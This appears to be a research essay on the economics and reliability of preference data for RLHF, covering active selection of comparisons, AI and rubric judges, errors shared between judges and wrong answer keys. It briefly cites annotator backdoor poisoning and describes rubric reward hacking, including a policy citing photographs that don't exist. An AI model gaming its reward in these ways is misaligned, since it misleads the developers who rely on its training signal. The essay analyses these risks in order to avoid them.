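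Using fewer labels also gives each annotator more influence. Someone who supplies 1,000 labels controls 0.5% of a set of 200,000 but 5% of a set of 20,000. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor began to transfer reliably to the policy when about 5% of the labels were poisoned.

Annotators would also have to answer between updates. Collecting 20,000 labels would take 64 people at a time about 16 hours of continuous work if each batch takes three minutes, or 11 days if each takes 50 minutes, as a code review might. Each batch has to wait for its slowest annotator, so if each annotator has a 1% chance of being late, 47% of batches will be delayed.

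Quality control is also harder, because by the time a reviewer discovers that an annotator was guessing, those labels have already influenced the policy and the choice of later questions. The developer could return to an earlier version of the models, but would lose some of the work done since. It could instead collect labels in larger batches and check them before training, but would then update the models less often.

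### Other ways of choosing comparisons

Reported gains from earlier methods were two to five times, according to Asghari and colleagues' literature review. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had already used uncertainty to choose comparisons, but updated only the reward model, not the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes two other methods from 2024. BAL-PM, which also takes the variety of prompts into account, reduced the number of labels needed by 33% to 68%. ADPO, which requests a label only when the model is unsure how far apart two answers are, reduced it by about half.

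Results from 2026 are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several selection rules on answers from 30 different models. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded the policy for exploring kinds of answers that earlier comparisons had barely covered. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random pairs in online DPO. None of the three papers collected new human labels.

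| Study | Who or what supplied the labels | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model | More than 10 times fewer labels than offline RLHF |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | At least 6 times fewer labels for DPO, about 1.5 times fewer for reward models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward model | 74.1% win rate after three rounds, against 72.5% for online DPO |
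| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | No consistent gain over random pairs |

The gain that Zhang and colleagues report amounts to a small saving in labels. Their method's win rate rose from 68.9% after two rounds to 74.1% after three. If the rise was steady, the method passed online DPO's final win rate of 72.5% about two-thirds of the way through the third round, with roughly 10% fewer labels.

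Which pairs are best to label also depends on whether the labels will be used for DPO or to train a reward model. Melikidze and colleagues found that, with DPO, choosing the most uncertain pairs raised average benchmark scores by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality raised scores by 0.120 to 0.127. For reward models, uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones.

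DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, so it benefits when one answer is clearly better. This conflicts with choosing uncertain pairs for labelling. Asghari and colleagues avoid the conflict by training the reward model on uncertain pairs and also training the policy on the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

Pairs of answers that differ clearly in quality may not need a label. For one method, Melikidze and colleagues simply assumed that an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model was better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. This method raised DPO scores by 0.137, the most of any they tested, though much of the gain came from a single chat benchmark. It was much worse than random pairs for training reward models.

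Oh and colleagues also favoured pairs with large gaps, but estimated them from the policy's own probabilities. All the candidates came from one policy with at most seven billion parameters, so their quality probably varied less than that of answers from 30 models. Active selection did help prevent collapse in the weakest model. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the reward models, its general benchmark scores fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection but barely changed under active selection. The scores under random selection also varied widely between runs.

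Active selection also made each cycle about 20 times slower in that study, which is a serious drawback when a model supplies labels for a fraction of a cent each. With human labels at $4 each, the extra computing would be easy to justify if it reduced the number of labels needed, but Oh and colleagues found little sign that it would.

Li and Yan (2025) proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some selection rules can waste labels for a very long time. Suppose a policy can write one good email and two bad ones. An existing method called VPO favours answers that might be better than a reference answer, which here is the good email. If VPO hasn't yet tried the good email, it may keep writing the two bad ones because they might be better. Annotators then compare the bad emails with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with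 the good one.

In Li and Yan's example, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for exp(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the largest reward the model considers possible and β is the penalty for moving away from the original policy. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. They propose comparing an answer from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, so the reference improves over time. Their proofs cover a fixed list of answers, not a language model.

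### What the saved labels are worth

Asghari and colleagues' method generates 32 answers per label, 16 to the labelled prompt and 16 to a new one, so 20,000 labels require 640,000 answers. Their offline method generates only four answers per label, two for the annotator and two for training the policy, but 200,000 labels require 800,000 answers. The new method uses much more compute per label, but not necessarily more in total.

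Writing and scoring the answers and updating both models would take about 100 chip-hours, or $200, assuming 1,000 tokens per prompt and answer, and H800 chips running at 10% utilisation for $2 an hour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prices 10,000 steps of RLHF for a 70-billion-parameter model at $9,600, based on 45 seconds per step and 64 GPUs at $1.20 an hour each. That figure can serve as a generous upper estimate.

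The table compares the value of the labels saved if the method needs 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 with the value saved if the gain is only twofold with real annotators.

| Price per label | 180,000 labels saved | 100,000 labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| $4 | $720,000 | $400,000 |
| $50 | $9 million | $5 million |

Even if the extra compute cost $9,600, saving 180,000 labels would pay for it if each label cost more than about 5 cents. At $50 per label, roughly the cost of a 50-minute code review at $67 an hour, each dollar of compute would save more than $900 of human work.

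These figures leave out the cost of developing the method by trial and error and of keeping annotators available between updates. At $1 a label, a saving of $100,000 might not cover the engineers' time, but at $50 a label the saving would be $5 million, which almost certainly would.

The price per label may also rise. The $4 price assumes that 20 minutes of scoring produces six pairs. If judging a single selected pair took ten minutes, that label would cost about $11. Using 90% fewer labels would then reduce the labelling bill by only about 70%. However, the model learns less from six overlapping pairs than from six separate ones.

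### Written answers or preference labels

A developer could also spend some of its annotation budget on demonstrations, which are written answers for the policy to imitate. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran more than 1,000 training experiments to find the best split between demonstrations and preference labels. They trained models of up to eight billion parameters on budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, covering summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. The models learned first from demonstrations and then from preference labels, mostly through DPO.

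With fewer than 1,000 examples, buying only demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew, increasing the share of preference labels usually worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

Training on preference labels alone worked badly, especially in mathematics. In one problem, two pairs of heels cost $33 and $66, and together they cost $5 less than a pair of boots. The untrained model answered that the boots cost $200. After training on 10,000 preference labels, it kept repeating a meaningless sum. When trained instead on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference labels, it worked through the steps and gave the correct answer, $104.

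DPO has what Raghavendra and colleagues call a cold-start problem. It discourages large departures from the starting model, and the untrained model often answered without showing any steps. A small number of demonstrations taught the model to show its steps, and preference labels could then improve its answers. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations raised results on analytical tests by 15 to 20%.

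That 10% is a share of examples, not of spending. Raghavendra and colleagues cite prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a preference label, so the two cost about the same. But a demonstration that takes 45 minutes at $67 an hour costs about $50. At that price, and with preference labels at $4 each, 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 labels would cost $86,000, with 58% going to the demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues tested demonstrations that cost up to ten times as much as labels, and still generally recommended buying more preference data after a few initial demonstrations.

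The exact split may matter less than these results suggest. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits gave results within 10% of the best. Good splits for small models usually worked for larger ones too, so a developer can test splits cheaply on small models before buying most of its data.

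A split that scores within 10% of the best one can still waste a lot of money. If the best split scores 80% on a mathematics test, a split that scores 72% is within that tolerance. Because extra data brings diminishing returns, the worse split might need several times as many examples to reach 80%. The wide range that Wang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the fourfold difference in *Balancing the Budget*.

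Some developers had already moved further towards preference labels. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* quotes Thomas Scialom, who helped lead post-training at Meta, as saying he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF. By then, the best models wrote more reliable demonstrations than people on all but the most specialised topics. A developer can therefore solve the cold-start problem with another model's demonstrations and spend its human-data budget on preference judgments.

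## Replacing human labels with AI judgments and automatic checks

Active selection reduces the number of labels people must supply. A developer can also use a language model to make the judgments, or a program if it can check the task's result. Each judgment then costs so little that the value of either method depends mainly on which mistakes it makes and how often it repeats them.

### Early AI feedback

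Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic chatbot to avoid harm without asking people which answers were harmful. The researchers instead wrote 16 principles, one of which asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Training went as follows:

1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It criticised and rewrote its answers in light of randomly chosen principles, and Anthropic trained a new model to imitate the rewritten versions.
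2. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A judge model read both, along with one of the principles, and chose A or B. The label was the probability it gave to each letter, such as 70% for A and 30% for B.
3. Anthropic trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then trained the policy as in ordinary RLHF.

People still supplied 43% of the labels. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave one answer a probability near 100% every time. Limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60% produced better results. This limit works much like the conservative loss.

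Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than chatbots trained on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But the comparison favoured AI feedback, because the people who supplied the human harmlessness labels had been free to reward evasive refusals, while Anthropic told the final evaluators to prefer answers that explained the chatbot's objections. The result therefore gives less support to the claim that the model judged more accurately than to the claim that rewriting principles is easier than relabelling a dataset. Too much training also had side effects, such as the chatbot telling people who sent harmful prompts "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

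Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the language model PaLM 2, then used each to train a small policy. PaLM 2 judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because it tended to favour one position. Human evaluators compared the trained policies with the starting model.

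| Human evaluators' verdict | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Reply more helpful than the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Reply harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Policies trained with AI labels and with human labels did about equally well on summaries and helpfulness, although the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices (74.2% accuracy on summaries, against 79.3% with human labels). Combining both kinds of label brought no improvement, but the AI labels covered comparisons that people had already judged, so this result doesn't show whether using AI to label additional comparisons would help.

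Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The AI figure is based on GPT-4's prices and assumes that the model reads 830 tokens and writes 61 tokens of reasoning, twice per label. The human figure is based on Google Cloud's list price for annotation and excludes the cost of training annotators. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a wider gap. Ranking nine answers to a prompt cost 0.35 yuan with a model, while three human annotators cost 6.3 yuan per pair. Having people compare all 36 pairs would therefore have cost about 650 times as much. The basic AI labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions, though a multi-stage procedure helped.

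### Model judges and rubrics in 2026

Lambert describes how AI feedback grew from simple comparisons into grading against rubrics, or written lists of criteria. A rubric for the landlord email might give three points for asking for the deposit back, two for explaining that scuffed paint is ordinary wear, one for avoiding emojis and one for not congratulating the user. The firm email gets all seven points and the effusive one five, so their rewards, as fractions of the total, might be 1.00 and 0.71.

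*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested five judges available this autumn. Three were low-priced language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Each judge assessed the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, all of which people had already rated.

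Jev's verdicts cost 6.3 cents in total, or about a thousandth of a cent each. Gemini's cost 325 times as much, but still only 0.4 cents each. At these rates, grading both landlord emails on 20 criteria would cost about 16 cents with Gemini and 0.05 cents with Jev, compared with $4 for a human preference label.

On yes-or-no criteria for chatbots' answers to health questions, the judges matched the human majority 70% to 80% of the time. On HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, the three language models matched people 39% to 55% of the time, while predicting the same ratings for every answer matched them 60% of the time. Only the Decider beat that baseline, with 63%. Most judges graded more strictly than people did, which explains some of the disagreement but matters less for preference labels than for ratings.

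Training against a rubric can also make answers worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, separated two causes. The first is a weak judge that gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, a problem that a stronger judge reduces. The second is a rubric that leaves out an important kind of failure. In that case, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. An email to a landlord could similarly gain points for mentioning evidence by referring to photographs that don't exist.

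### Dividing the work between people and models

A developer can also send human annotators only the comparisons where their judgment is likely to help most. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Lester Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. This mixture produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels.

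A simpler rule is to ask people whenever the model judge is unsure. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a similar rule that sent a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model instead of to people. Even with ideal thresholds for uncertainty, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, largely because the second judge tended to make the same mistakes. People might make different mistakes, but under this rule they would never see the judge's confident errors. Developers therefore also need people to check a random sample of confident verdicts.

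*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human judgments to guide AI labelling of 40 million comparisons, nearly all of them from public datasets. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels. Language models then labelled other comparisons, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human-checked ones, and looked for new comparisons that resembled its mistakes. If the reward model gave the correct choice a probability p, the number of similar comparisons they retrieved was

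k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A mistake brought in eight new comparisons, and a correct prediction made with 75% confidence brought in two. After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million comparisons. A second stage filtered the rest without human annotators. One of its filters was a reward model trained only on human-checked labels. About 26 million comparisons remained.

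The researchers measured each part's effect in a single round. Filtering with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3. Including human-checked examples in the AI judge's prompt added 0.9 points.

The human contribution also depended on AI. In a separate experiment, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with search engines and AI assistants as well. The 0.1-point gain from AI labelling probably understates what it can do now, because the team could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of mid-2025 for large-scale labelling, and models have improved greatly since then.

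Skywork's team reversed the 14 million labels its filter had rejected and added them to the training data, which raised the largest model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Yeh and Li, however, found that flipping labels was usually worse than removing them. Skywork's human-checked data may have made its filter more reliable, but the team didn't check the reversed labels.

### The falling cost of a judgment

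The economic case for AI judges is that models keep getting cheaper while people's wages don't fall. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI summary). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

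At that rate, an AI label that cost 6 cents in 2023 would cost about 0.003 cents three years later. If a human label still cost 67 cents, it would cost about 25,000 times as much as the AI label, up from 11 times in 2023. This projection is rough because the cost of answering science questions may not fall at the same rate as the cost of judging emails.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Louis Zhu of Oxford, 2026; not the Zhu of Zhu and Kang) found a much slower decline. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, so its estimate suits a developer that is satisfied with a judge as good as last year's. A developer that always wants the best judge may save nothing, although it gets better judgments for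 its money.

Replacing a $4 human label with a 0.4-cent AI label saves 99.9% of the cost. Another 13-fold fall in the price of AI labels would save less than a tenth of a percentage point more, so accuracy then matters far more than price.

### Errors that models share

Repeating a judgment reduces error only if the mistakes are at least partly independent. If human annotators each err 25% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote of enough annotators will err less often than an AI judge that always errs on the same 15% of comparisons.

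| Judgments per comparison | Human majority wrong | AI majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 15% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 15% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 15% |

A single AI label is more accurate than a single human label, but labels from five people are more accurate together than any number of repeated labels from the same AI judge. If the judge's mistakes had a shared cause, such as convincing fake links, a reward model trained on its labels would learn the same bias.

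AI judges are not perfectly consistent, but averaging several runs may not help. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 reason about each summary comparison 16 times and averaged the results. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the largest fall when sampling was most random. They suspected that random sampling produced worse reasoning.

Using different models is a more promising idea, but they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The study estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

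n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. The panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a test that asked which of two answers was better.

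Newer models still share many of their errors. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, language models repeated Jev's mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts on its most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so other good judges are more likely to share the mistakes that a better judge still makes.

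Human errors are correlated too, so the table's second column is an ideal that real annotators won't reach. For example, the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues overlooked errors in answers that sounded authoritative. Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for models, so people's judgments were more independent but far from fully so. The comparison also favors people, because the human majority defined the correct answer and a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

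A few human labels may therefore be most useful where people and models make different mistakes. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the ground-truth data needed by more than half.

### What automatic checks leave to people

With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, so the developer doesn't need anyone's opinion of each answer. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the policy attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, and the size of the training push is

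advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The policy becomes more likely to write answers like the correct ones, and no person has to read any of them.

People still have to write or check the problems, answer keys and tests, and mistakes in these affect every attempt. If the answer key is wrong and only one of the 16 attempts matches it, that attempt gets +3.87 and the other 15, including any correct ones, get −0.26. Running more attempts doesn't help, because the program compares them all with the same wrong answer.

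*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that verifiable rewards are useful only where answers can be checked. Developers can use rubrics for other tasks, or combine the two. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones did better than using either alone.

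### Wrong answer keys

Two papers from 2025 suggested that wrong answer keys do little harm. Shao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems whose answers were supposedly all wrong. On the mathematics test MATH-500, it scored within 5% of a model trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues reported large improvements even after flipping up to 40% of rewards at random.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute both findings. They object that Lv and colleagues' random flips don't resemble real checks, which usually give the same verdict on the same answer. A wrong answer key repeats the same errors, so they can't cancel out over many attempts the way random flips partly can.

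Zhu and Kang object that many of the "wrong" answers in Shao and colleagues' work were right. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Sometimes the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers, then used a checking program and a GPT-5 judge to find and remove "wrong" answers that matched any of them. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They found no errors in a final manual check of 100 of the judge's decisions.

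They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on the remaining wrong answers. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two sets of competition problems than after training on correct answers. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When the answer key consisted of random numbers, training made the model worse.

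The wrong answers came from the original model's mistakes, so they were easy for the policy to reproduce. The policy's average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the correct ones. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training on the wrong answers was going better.

The two sides disagree less than the word "destructive" suggests. Shao and colleagues reported a gap of up to 5% on MATH-500, and Zhu and Kang found 9%. The model trained entirely on wrong answers still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, although it solved fewer problems when both had several. With 10% of answers wrong, the loss in accuracy was about 1.5%. But every level of error did some harm, and changing the algorithm didn't remove it. Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to GRPO with half the answers wrong, including one that was given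 the exact error rate. None was consistently better than plain GRPO, and all were 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than GRPO trained on correct answers.

Human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and had one researcher correct each example and another verify the correction. They found errors in 372 of the 600, or 62%. They then trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions separately. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original data.

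This experiment is more relevant to developers because the errors were real, though it covers only one kind of task. It also shows why cheap compute doesn't remove the need for careful human work. Zhu and Kang tested only tasks with definite answers, so their results don't show how errors in rubrics affect training.

### What developers still buy from people

Paid human work has moved towards designing tasks and deciding what counts as success. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on Chinese and American data vendors, says a typical order now includes a task, a simulated environment and a way to check the result. In one example, a manager tells an AI agent, "I want to go to Shanghai next week to see someone, please arrange it." The vendor has to build a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that respond to the agent's actions and can be reset for the next attempt.

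A program can confirm that an agent sent an email, but the email may have gone to the wrong person or lacked an attachment. Whether the agent planned a trip well also depends on what the manager and the other person wanted. Vendors pay specialists to turn such requirements into criteria, sometimes more than 100 for a single task. They need people who have done the work because many choices that lawyers or analysts make never appear on public websites. A company's old records can show what an employee did, but they often leave out the reasons.

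Industry sources told Huxiu that a record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $420), and a complete record of a workplace task for about 10,000 yuan. Developers then use compute to expand the data they buy, for example by rewriting 100,000 items into 300,000. Vendors' work also needs checking. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and that 59.4% of 138 tasks examined had substantial problems.

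Developers still pay for simple ratings of tone, including those from Project Lily. At Jev's price, using a model to check a million emails for emojis would cost about $13, but the developer first has to learn from people whether they mind emojis in emails.
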